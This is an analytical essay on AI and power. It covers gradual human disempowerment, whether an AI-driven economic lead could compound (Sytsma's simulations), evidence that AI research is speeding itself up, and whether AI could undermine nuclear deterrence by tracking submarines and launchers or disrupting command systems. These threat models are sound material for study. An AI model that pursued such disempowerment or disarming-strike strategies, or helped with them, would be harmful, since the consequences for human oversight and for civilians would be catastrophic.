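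A parliament could lose power in both ways. Suppose it would keep a reserve of 50,000 trained soldiers if left to itself, but its AI adviser persuades it to disband them. The adviser has changed one decision. The parliament can still legally reject the next recommendation, but it can no longer guarantee that the country could defend itself without machines. The model leaves out a third kind of power, which is shaping what people want so that they feel no grievance. That is a serious omission for anyone worried about culture. The model also defines a loss of control without providing evidence that any parliament has suffered one.

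*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democratic institutions to check the power of AI and the companies behind it, arguing that democratic oversight has done nothing to reverse the inequality that private power creates. This overlooks the progressive taxes and public pensions that elected governments have introduced, and the monopolies they have broken up. However, voters won most of those reforms when they could also strike, so the reforms do not show what votes could achieve without that pressure.

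### Whether people could notice the loss and reverse it

A gradual loss of influence leaves time to study the problem, whereas a coup may succeed before anyone can respond. Davidson therefore thinks people will later understand the problem better and have better AI to help them respond. If everyone were losing power, everyone would also have a strong motive to stop the loss.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence and having no realistic means of ever restoring it. Dependence on machines need not lead to this. Modern cities, for example, depend completely on electricity, but their residents can still replace the officials who regulate it.

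The drift could remove the means of reversing it. Strikes and mutinies could force a reversal, and trained human staff could make one possible, but all of these disappear as machines take over. A state that brought people back would also be weaker for a time unless its rivals did the same. *Policy myopia* adds that governments may keep postponing a slow problem because there is always a more visible emergency.

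Events in 2026 partly support both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic noticed dangers in their own systems and delayed some of their work, which is the kind of response Davidson expects. Trump refused to slow AI development because he feared losing ground to China, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict. But the dangers that prompted the companies to act included an attack on another company's systems, and a gradual loss of influence might never produce such a clear warning.

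One critic of *Gradual disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more empirical claims. Without them, it is hard to know what to watch for. Governments could measure what share of their revenue depends on wages, how many people would have to cooperate in a military operation, and how often officials reject an AI system's advice. They could also test whether a ministry can do its job for a month without AI. A steady fall in these measures would show that people had less to bargain with, though it would not prove that they had lost their influence.

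*Token Taxes* proposes taxing the output of AI systems, and passing the law before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. The tax could pay for public services after wages fall. But it would also make the government depend on AI for its income, so the government could stop needing taxpayers, as rentier states do. Citizens would be safer if they settled who controls the money while the government still needs their work and taxes. A country that acted alone might still lose AI business to a rival with lower taxes.

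## Whether an economic lead would compound or fade

A country that taxed AI more heavily than its rivals would probably grow more slowly for a while. If leads in AI fade, it could catch up later. If they compound, a small loss of growth could leave it permanently behind, and every government would have a stronger reason to race.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues, with several conditions, that an economic lead could compound. He asks whether the country that leads in AI could grow to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage without having attacked anyone or broken any international norm. Davidson calls the essay speculative and sets aside what other countries' armed forces might do to stop the leader.

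### How one economy could outgrow the rest

In recent history, national economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both double every 30 years, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson expects AGI to make growth accelerate. Today an economy can't quickly turn its output into more workers. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more chips and robots, which produce more output to reinvest. The growth rate then rises as the economy gets larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

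He illustrates the idea with the equation d*y*/d*t* = *ky*², where *y* is the size of an economy, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The percentage growth rate is *ky*, so it is twice as high in an economy twice as large. An economy that starts at size *y*₀ reaches *y*₀/(1 − *ky*₀*t*) at time *t*.

Suppose two separate economies start at sizes 2 and 1. When *kt* reaches 0.25, they have grown to 4 and 1.33, so the larger is three times the size of the smaller. When *kt* reaches 0.45, they have grown to 20 and 1.82, a ratio of 11. With equal exponential growth, the ratio would have stayed at 2. The equation makes the larger economy infinite at *kt* = 0.5, which is impossible, so it can only describe a period before physical limits slow growth. Davidson thinks economies would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to pull far ahead. He considers doubling times of weeks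 plausible at the limits of technology.

The equation also leaves out every factor except size, though small countries today often grow faster than large ones by trading with them and copying their technology. Most of Davidson's essay is about whether a leader could prevent this.

### What the leader would have to do

If countries trade freely, a country's growth depends more on the size of its trading bloc than on its own size. If the United States kept its present quarter of world output while all other countries traded together and had the same AI, they would act as one economy three times the size of the American one. By the time the American economy had grown by a third, theirs would be nine times its size. Davidson therefore concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

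He thinks the United States might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. A 25 percent share can't rise eightfold, so the estimate only works if American output rises eightfold relative to the rest of the world's. That ratio would go from one third to eight thirds, giving the United States a 73 percent share. China might also pass half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

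Britain's experience, however, gives some reason to doubt that an economic lead would compound. Britain tried to keep its industrial lead by restricting the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, but other countries industrialised anyway.

No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States would struggle to replace them. Davidson replies that if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. But some countries might lose more than others. If the United States had 60 percent of world output and only American output fell to a third, its share would drop to 33 percent. The leader might avoid such a shock by reducing its dependence gradually, or by threatening to end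 trade to get better terms. A bloc that included the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan would have much less to replace than the United States alone.

Davidson finds copying the hardest objection to answer. A follower can study technologies that the leader had to discover. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, it published a graph showing how performance improved with more computing time. In Davidson's view, the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. A rival can also train on the outputs of any model that a company sells access to, and take apart any robot or chip it buys.

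American companies would also have strong reasons to help the technology spread. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by teaching German workers to build robots in German factories. The German government could tax that production, and each generation of robots would build the next one in Germany. For this reason, Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run and might lose customers to Chinese companies.

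Copying might still be too slow to help. If the leader's industry advanced at 100 times today's pace, a rival that took a year to copy a product would be behind by what is now a century of progress. This would be a serious problem for a country whose engineers work without advanced AI. A rival with nearly equal AI could speed up its copying too, and it would start from a working product rather than from scratch. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the leader keeps its best AI to itself.

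Davidson's conditions are demanding. The leader must produce more than half of world output, accept a temporary loss of income, be able to control its own companies, and try hard to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a coalition of the United States and its allies might do this to authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls on chips. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also do it. An ordinary American government would face opposition from companies that wanted to sell abroad and from voters who disliked impoverishing friendly democracies.

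Members of a coalition might also worry about setting a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and exclude the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop them if they shared an ideology or could bind themselves not to split.

A leading country that met all the conditions could still lose its lead once technology reached its limits and other countries caught up. Davidson suggests that it could make the lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so most of the energy that could be used is in space, and a country with 90 percent of world output could keep that share by taking 90 percent of the resources there. The idea does little to show that a country would get that far ahead, unless the first country to reach space could take nearly everything.

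### A model of leads that feed themselves

Davidson ends up unsure whether copying would be fast enough to prevent one country's dominance. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, treats the speed of copying as one of several unknowns and calculates what happens as they vary.

His model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower, which may be countries or blocs. The technology gap, *x*, is the difference in how good their AI is. The deployment gap, *z*, is the difference in how widely their economies use it. The hardware gap, *h*, is the difference in their capacity to run it, including chips, data centres and electricity. Together these determine the income gap, *y*. All four gaps are natural logarithms of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 means equality, 0.7 means the leader has about twice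 as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

The leader begins with a temporary head start in all three. Once that has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

- Change in *x* = λx × *x* + β × (*z* or *h*, whichever is smaller)
- Change in *z* = ρ × *x* + λz × *z* − τ × (*z* − *h*), where the last term applies only if *z* is larger than *h*
- Change in *h* = μ × *y* + λh × *h*

The three λ values show how each gap changes on its own. A negative value means the gap tends to close, as rivals copy the technology or build their own data centres. For example, a λx of −0.14 would halve the technology gap every five years. τ shows how strongly a hardware shortage limits deployment, and the other symbols link the gaps to one another. The table gives the ranges Sytsma used in his simulations and his values for two illustrative cases.

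| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations | "Development flywheel" | "Stable gap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λx | Tendency of the technology gap to close or widen by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.2 | −0.15 |
| λz | Tendency of the deployment gap to close | −0.36 to −0.09 | −0.2 | −0.15 |
| λh | Tendency of the hardware gap to close | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.2 | −0.15 |
| β | How much using AI widely improves it | 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
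| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| μ | How much of an income lead goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A lead can become self-reinforcing in three ways. The simplest is an intelligence explosion, in which λx is positive and better AI widens the technology gap by itself. λx combines self-improvement with copying, so it is positive only if the leader improves its AI faster than the follower can catch up by copying.

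The other two can happen even when λx is negative. In a *development flywheel*, people use the leader's AI widely, the developers learn from that use, and the better AI then attracts more use. If hardware is plentiful, the gap widens when

βρ > λx × λz.

The left side measures how strongly technology and deployment reinforce each other, and the right side measures how quickly the gaps in both close. If the left side is larger, a lead in deployment creates a technology lead big enough to widen the deployment lead.

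If hardware is scarce, extra demand can't increase use until someone builds more data centres. The leader can still pull ahead by spending its higher income on hardware, which lets it run more AI, learn more and earn more. Sytsma calls this a *hardware-reinvestment loop*. When investment responds quickly to income, the gap widens if

βμ > λx × (λh + μ).

Here λh + μ is the rate at which the hardware gap closes after counting the leader's reinvestment. A shortage of chips can protect the leader rather than the follower if the leader can afford to build more.

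Sytsma's "development flywheel" case satisfies both conditions. With plentiful hardware, βρ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, far above λx × λz, which is 0.04. With scarce hardware, βμ is 0.09, above the right side of the condition, which is −0.2 × (−0.2 + 0.1) = 0.02. The lead therefore compounds either way. The equations imply that the logarithmic gap would eventually double about once a year with plentiful hardware and about every four and a half years with scarce hardware.

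In the "stable gap" case, the lead would grow if hardware were plentiful, because βρ (0.08) exceeds λx × λz (0.0225). With scarce hardware, the lead fades, because βμ is only 0.01, which is less than −0.15 × (−0.15 + 0.05) = 0.015. Once the faster changes have died out, the lead takes about 32 years to halve, so for a government facing a crisis in ten years, it could matter almost as much as a permanent one.

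### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different random values. He varied the length of the head start and whether investment responded quickly or slowly to productivity, which he calls fast and slow capital. He calls a run convergent if the gaps eventually close, and marks a divergent one as extreme if the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. With fast capital, he found:

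| Length of head start | Gaps eventually close | Gaps widen, but income gap stays under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common but hardly changes how often gaps close. With a six-month head start, 52.8 percent of gaps reach 100-fold, and slow capital reduces that share to 44.8 percent. Slow capital gives the follower more time but can't stop a lead that is already reinforcing itself through technology and deployment.

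About 96 percent of the 100-fold cases had a positive λx, meaning that the technology lead reinforced itself. Only 82 cases reached a 100-fold gap without this effect, and 80 of those relied on the hardware loop. The development flywheel drove only the other two, because deployment usually grows until it runs short of hardware. Sytsma's short summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to the 100-fold gap of about 14.5 years without self-reinforcing technology and about ten years with it, though some runs with it took as little as three.

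The hardware loop matters for China because it doesn't require the best AI. In the summary, Sytsma suggests that China's ability to build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale could give it an advantage even if it never led at the frontier. He also cites DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that appeared to match leading American ones in January 2025, as evidence that a follower can close a gap in capability. But he adds that such a model does not by itself close the gaps in deployment and hardware.

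### How much a follower could do about it

Sytsma also tested policies the follower could use against the leader. In each of the 100-fold cases, he changed the model's values to represent a policy once the leader's income reached five times the follower's. One policy, "full-stack denial", slows the leader's research and restricts its chips and supply chains. Its strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap within 20 years in only 11.5 percent of the cases with self-reinforcing AI progress, compared with 92.8 percent of those without. Where it failed, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing progress and 6.9 years without.

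"Ecosystem containment", or keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, did much worse. Even the strongest version prevented only 0.8 percent of the cases with self-reinforcing progress and 19.3 percent of the rest. Acting earlier helped. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases when the follower began early enough, but its success rate fell quickly as the gap grew.

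The contrast between 11.5 and 92.8 percent depends partly on how Sytsma modeled denial. His strongest version lowers λx by only 0.06, so if λx starts at 0.3, it falls to 0.24 and the technology lead still reinforces itself. A policy that crippled the leader's research could have a much larger effect. The result shows that moderate restrictions would come too late against strong self-reinforcement, but it doesn't rule out stronger policies.

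The follower would also need the means to carry out such a policy. The United States uses controls on advanced chips, one of Sytsma's examples of denial, against China. If China fell behind, it could restrict exports of minerals and components, but it could not cut the United States off from the best chips, which American companies design and America's partners make. A desperate follower might also consider attacking the leader's AI projects, which Sytsma does not model.

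### Why the percentages are not probabilities

Sytsma gave each uncertain quantity a range and made every value in that range equally likely, so the percentages measure how much of the chosen ranges leads to each outcome. He warns against reading them as forecasts. The 53 percent result does not mean that a country with a six-month lead has a 53 percent chance of becoming 100 times as rich as its rival.

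The range for λx has the greatest effect. It runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of the draws are positive, which makes technology self-reinforcing. In this model, a positive λx also guarantees that the gaps will widen, so most of the roughly 80 percent of runs that diverged were bound to do so before the simulation started. If Sytsma had set the upper limit at 0.10, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive.

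Whether λx is positive has a large effect on the main result. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those, or about 78 percent, reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 others did, or about 5 percent. At these rates, someone who put the chance of a self-reinforcing technology lead at 10 percent would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13 percent, and someone who put it at 90 percent would get about 70 percent. Sytsma's statement in the summary that decisive dynamics don't require exceptional assumptions is true of gaps that widen at all, but the 100-fold gaps depend overwhelmingly on a self-reinforcing technology lead, which no country has yet been shown to have.

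Sytsma based the upper limit of 0.50 on estimates that AI software had been improving at a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year, which means its efficiency doubled every six months. He assumed that automating AI research would make this four times as fast, adding 4.2 a year. He also assumed that half of the extra progress would matter for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of that half would remain as a lasting gap between the countries. Multiplying 4.2 by a half and then by a quarter gives about 0.53. The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research. A follower that did so seven months later would speed up too, but Sytsma keeps λx constant for all 20 years.

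The values for β and ρ are even less certain. Sytsma says these effects have no empirical precedent, so he let both values vary from zero to one. He also drew every value independently, although in reality some would probably be correlated. For instance, a government that kept its best models secret would slow copying but might lose the foreign customers whose use of its AI would help improve it.

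Some runs classed as divergent had modest outcomes. Those that stayed below 100-fold ended with an average income gap of only 1.3-fold after 20 years, which the leader could reach by growing about 1.3 percentage points faster each year. Many pairs of countries have had growth differences of that size without one dominating the other. A 100-fold gap over the same period requires a difference of about 26 percentage points a year.

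The 100-fold gap in Sytsma's model is in income per person. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if the United States led by that much, its total economy would be about 25 times as large as China's. That would still be an enormous advantage, but Sytsma does not claim that it would let the leader force anyone to obey. He leaves out alliances, other countries' responses and the possibility that people lose control of the AI.

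Some of Sytsma's simplifications probably make large gaps too common. He notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, fewer leads would compound, and those that did would level off at a very large size. He also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour. When he relaxes this assumption in an appendix, a decisive economic advantage remains possible, although a lead in deployment adds less to income while people still do much of the work.

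### Whether AI research already accelerates itself

Much therefore depends on whether AI progress speeds up further AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes two ideas that writers often confuse. A *feedback loop* exists when AI helps to build later AI, as it has for a long time. *Self-sustaining acceleration* is the much stronger idea that AI would keep speeding up AI progress even if nobody added more human researchers or computing power for training.

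Even full automation of research does not guarantee such acceleration, because good ideas may get harder to find. Aschenbrenner tried to answer this objection. Suppose that doubling AI's ability doubles the speed of research, but the next doubling takes three times as much research. That doubling will take one and a half times as long as the one before, so progress will slow down even though AI is still improving itself.

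The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic is good evidence of a strong feedback loop. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, but stressed that this estimate was uncertain. METR was also confident that the acceleration did not come from Anthropic expanding its training compute faster than before.

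The study doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating with a fixed supply of computing power. Compute growing at its old rate can still contribute to progress, even if it didn't cause the acceleration. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

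METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year, but the figures are also compatible with a bottleneck that already exists. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast, in line with the Anthropic staff's estimate, and left the other half unchanged, research as a whole would go about 1.85 times as fast, which is close to what METR measured. Even infinitely fast AI could then only double the original pace until it learned to do the other half.

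Other evidence suggests that AI is taking over more of the work, but unevenly. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 35 percent of those that involved launching them and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. OpenAI says people remain central to its research. These are the company's own measurements, and a higher success rate doesn't translate directly into faster progress.

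In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at customer prices, 62 percent more than in September. This shows how useful researchers find it, but it also means the computing power devoted to research has been growing quickly. Any acceleration at OpenAI that depends on such growth is not self-sustaining in the strict sense.

Surveys of staff are weaker evidence. When OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 percent. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) criticised the company's reliance on a similar survey, objecting to the small sample and the wording of the questions. It also cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers about AI's usefulness.

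Sceptics doubt that an intelligence explosion has begun. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) made this case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September, less than six weeks before METR published its study. A doubling of speed does not prove him wrong, since progress could settle at the new pace. Several more doublings without a matching rise in staff and computing power would be much harder to reconcile with his view.

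Clear proof that AI research had become self-sustaining would not settle whether the leading country's advantage compounds, because in Sytsma's model λx also depends on how much of the leader's progress its rivals can copy. If American research doubled in speed and Chinese developers stayed seven months behind, the gap in ability would double once and then stop growing. It would keep widening only if American research continued to speed up or Chinese developers fell further behind. OpenAI wants governments to require AI companies to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. Such reports would help show how fast the leader is progressing, but estimating λx would also require comparable evidence from Chinese companies.

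## Whether AI could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation

Even an enormous economic lead may give a state little power over a rival that can destroy its cities. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet they can rarely force it to do anything it strongly opposes. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, used this example in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He argues that a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on wealth or weapons than on which side will accept a greater risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will usually accept more risk than a foreign government that wants to replace it.

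Much of the dispute over decisive advantage depends on whether AI could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the first state to build AGI will not "rule the world". If AGI can disable a rival's arsenal, the first state with AGI could soon be the only nuclear power and dictate terms to everyone else.

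Even if nuclear deterrence holds, it protects only the interests for which a state would plausibly risk nuclear war. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States had too little at stake to risk its own cities. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with much better AI to win more conflicts of this kind. If China won the AI race, they think the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but probably not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. That would be an example of what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance.

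An attacker could try to destroy a rival's weapons before they launch, cut off the leaders who would order a launch, or shoot down the missiles in flight. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive all three. But Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s.

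### Finding submarines

Missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but the ocean is noisy and distorts sound. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide underwater.

AI could help find submarines by combining signals that are too weak to be useful separately, such as a faint sound on sonar, a magnetic reading from a steel hull and a slight surface wake on satellite radar. Pimpale imagines dense networks of radar and laser satellites sweeping the oceans. He says some lasers could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear weather. Satellites would reveal a submarine's position only temporarily, so in his scenario underwater drones would keep following it.

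The drones may be the hardest part. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, notes that they would have to stay quiet and at sea for long periods. A small drone carries little power and cannot easily send messages through water. Watching enough of the ocean would therefore require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

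The defender can also respond by sabotaging sensors near its coast, jamming their signals or playing recordings of a submarine to create false targets. Russia and China generally keep their missile submarines close to home, where they are easier to protect. Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the technologies that threaten submarines can also guard them against pursuers.

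Eli Sanchez compared quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (*International Security*). He found a real improvement only in AI-enhanced passive sonar, which listens without sending out pulses, and he expects that improvement to be incremental. He sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that can survive an attack today. *Fluid Foundations* is more pessimistic, warning that advances in ocean sensing could make the sea more transparent than ever. Civilian needs such as climate research increasingly drive these advances.

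Sanchez's conclusion is good evidence about the next few years but weaker evidence about the mid-2030s, especially if AI speeds up research. It also doesn't apply to submarines that are already easy to find. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often able to track Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Even then, the Navy could not have destroyed them all at once. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one might still lose most of its large cities.

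### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which move between hiding places. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and software can learn to recognise launchers from public photographs of military parades. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) concluded that the United States and others were becoming better able to attack mobile nuclear forces.

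Horowitz points out that after finding a truck-mounted launcher, an attacker must still send its position to a weapon, and the launcher may have moved by the time the weapon arrives. The attacker would have to find and hit every such launcher in a very large country while also striking submarines and missile silos.

The defender can cheaply make the search harder by hanging netting over roads, building decoy trucks and driving its launchers faster, none of which requires advanced AI. In a crisis, it could also attack the satellites, although that might escalate the conflict. MacDonald (2023) argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that other researchers have vastly underestimated how hard mobile missiles are to track because they assume the missiles' crews will operate badly.

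Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, which removes some of the defender's old advantages. Decoys would then become more important, and AI could make them more convincing. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may become a "fog of war machine" that helps those who hide. An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that AI could insert false images into a satellite feed or direct underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. A country far behind in AI might be unable to do this well, but it could still build dummy trucks.

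### Disrupting command and control

An attacker could try to stop the order to fire from reaching an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of finding every weapon. The American network for nuclear command, control and communications has more than 150 systems, including satellites that watch for launches, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten such a network, and the hardest to assess. They might delay an order to fire or blind the sensors that warn of an attack.

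The network's variety is its main protection. States use several channels with different software, and some equipment may not be digital. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct nuclear hit. A cyberattack would also need lasting access to the network, and a defender that discovered the intruder might think a nuclear attack had begun. Hackers might still delay retaliation for minutes or hours, which would give the attacker more time to find the remaining weapons.

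A state can prepare for the loss of its leaders by arranging to retaliate without new orders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's instructions for what to do if the country is destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter. According to Horowitz, most accounts agree that if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. An attacker therefore could not be sure that silencing the leadership would prevent retaliation, and against a system like Perimeter, doing so could trigger it.

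### Missile defence

A defence against long-range missiles has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them. AI could predict the warheads' paths, help distinguish them from decoys and perhaps design lighter interceptors. But it would have to learn what decoys look like partly from a rival's missile tests, which the rival could deliberately make misleading.

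Scale is a bigger problem. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop a North Korean attack, but not a Russian one. Interceptors in space can hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases decoys, but most will be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given time. According to the online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. At that rate, 40,000 interceptors could stop about 25 such missiles launched together from the same area. Stopping a faster modern missile would take many times as many interceptors.

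A state facing missile defences can build more missiles, add decoys or attack the interceptors. It can also bypass the defences by smuggling in a weapon or delivering one underwater. Russia says it is developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon for this purpose, though outsiders disagree about how close it is to deployment. A space-based defence would also take years to build, and rivals would see the work and have time to prepare.

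### Whether AI could make a disarming strike affordable

Pimpale accepts that a disarming strike is extremely difficult today, but thinks the main obstacle is cost rather than physics. He uses a *cost-exchange ratio*, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so defence is a losing investment. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the ratio would favour the defender.

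He expects the leader's AI to reduce the cost of military hardware about tenfold because so much of the money goes to engineers, managers and paperwork. A tenfold cut would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, but the $100,000 in his example would require a hundredfold cut. Equal costs would still be a great improvement on the Cold War, but cheap decoys could put the defence at a disadvantage again.

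Pimpale's evidence comes from two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. About half to two thirds of their spending goes to research and administration, and the rest goes to production. If AI eliminated the research and administration costs but left production costs unchanged, total spending would fall only to between a third and a half of its present level. A tenfold reduction would require much cheaper production too. Pimpale's partial answer is that the price of parts also includes a lot of research and testing. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, though its physical components may cost only a few thousand.

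Pimpale's argument also requires that the leader's rivals not get similar savings. If China's AI were nearly as good, China could use it to build cheaper missiles and better decoys. The argument therefore depends on a large gap in AI capabilities. The lag of a few months that researchers now measure would not be enough unless AI turned it into a much larger gap in weapons.

Pimpale also thinks AI could weaken moral restraint. More accurate weapons could destroy silos with smaller explosions and much less fallout, which he says might reduce a strike's death toll from tens of millions to tens of thousands. That figure assumes the strike works, and if it failed, retaliation could kill millions of the attacker's own people.

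### How close to perfect a strike must be

Suppose a rival has 400 warheads and an attacker destroys each one with the same probability, *p*, independently of the others. The average number of survivors is 400 × (1 − *p*), and the chance that none survives is *p*⁴⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | about 1 in 800 million |
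| 99% | 4 | about 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | about 67% |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | about 96% |

Even with a 99 percent success rate against each warhead, the attacker would face a 98 percent chance that at least one survived. If missile defence stopped 90 percent of the surviving warheads, the combined success rate would rise to 99.9 percent, and the chance that none got through would be about 67 percent. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is therefore right that partial measures could achieve much more in combination than separately, but the attacker would still have about a one in three chance of losing at least one city.

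Warheads do not survive independently, because those on the same submarine are destroyed together. If the 400 warheads were on eight submarines with 50 each, and the attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each submarine, an average of 20 warheads would still survive. The chance that none survived would be about 66 percent instead of almost zero, but if the attacker missed even one submarine, at least 50 warheads would survive.

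Losing command links could disable all the surviving warheads at once. An attack that left 20 warheads might have a 90 percent chance of cutting every link to them. If the crews could not fire without orders, the attacker would have a 90 percent chance of avoiding immediate retaliation. The calculation that treats each warhead as independent would have put that chance at almost zero, so it can make an arsenal look safer than it is.

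A single software flaw could also ruin the attack by causing many misses at once. Suppose the attacker's software normally has a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each of 400 warheads, but there is a 5 percent chance that a hidden flaw makes it miss half of them. That risk lowers the chance of destroying all 400 only from 96 to 91 percent, but in one case out of 20, about 200 warheads would survive.

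Testing could not rule out such a flaw. The attacker can practise tracking its own submarines and launch missiles at test ranges, but it cannot rehearse the whole attack on its rival's forces without appearing to start a war. It must test against models of the rival's networks, which are only as accurate as its knowledge of those networks. Even if realistic tests were possible, an attacker would need about 30,000 successes in a row to be 95 percent confident that its failure rate was below one in 10,000. If every test used the same mistaken model of the enemy, those successes would be very little evidence that the attack would work. Lalwani therefore doubts that a president would trust an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese weapon.

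But a government might not need complete success. Most academic experts think a strike that leaves even 10 percent of a large arsenal is pointless, because the retaliation would still be devastating. The American government has long favoured *damage limitation*, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, so the ability to reduce the damage is worth having. On this view, AI could make American threats more credible long before it made the United States safe from retaliation. Leaders would still have to decide how much damage is acceptable, and they may not know their answer until a crisis.

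### Whether a sudden lead could open a window

Most of these limits depend on the rival having time to respond. According to Winter-Levy, a temporary "window of vulnerability" opens if AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than a threatened state can adapt. He thinks very rapid AI progress would make such windows more dangerous.

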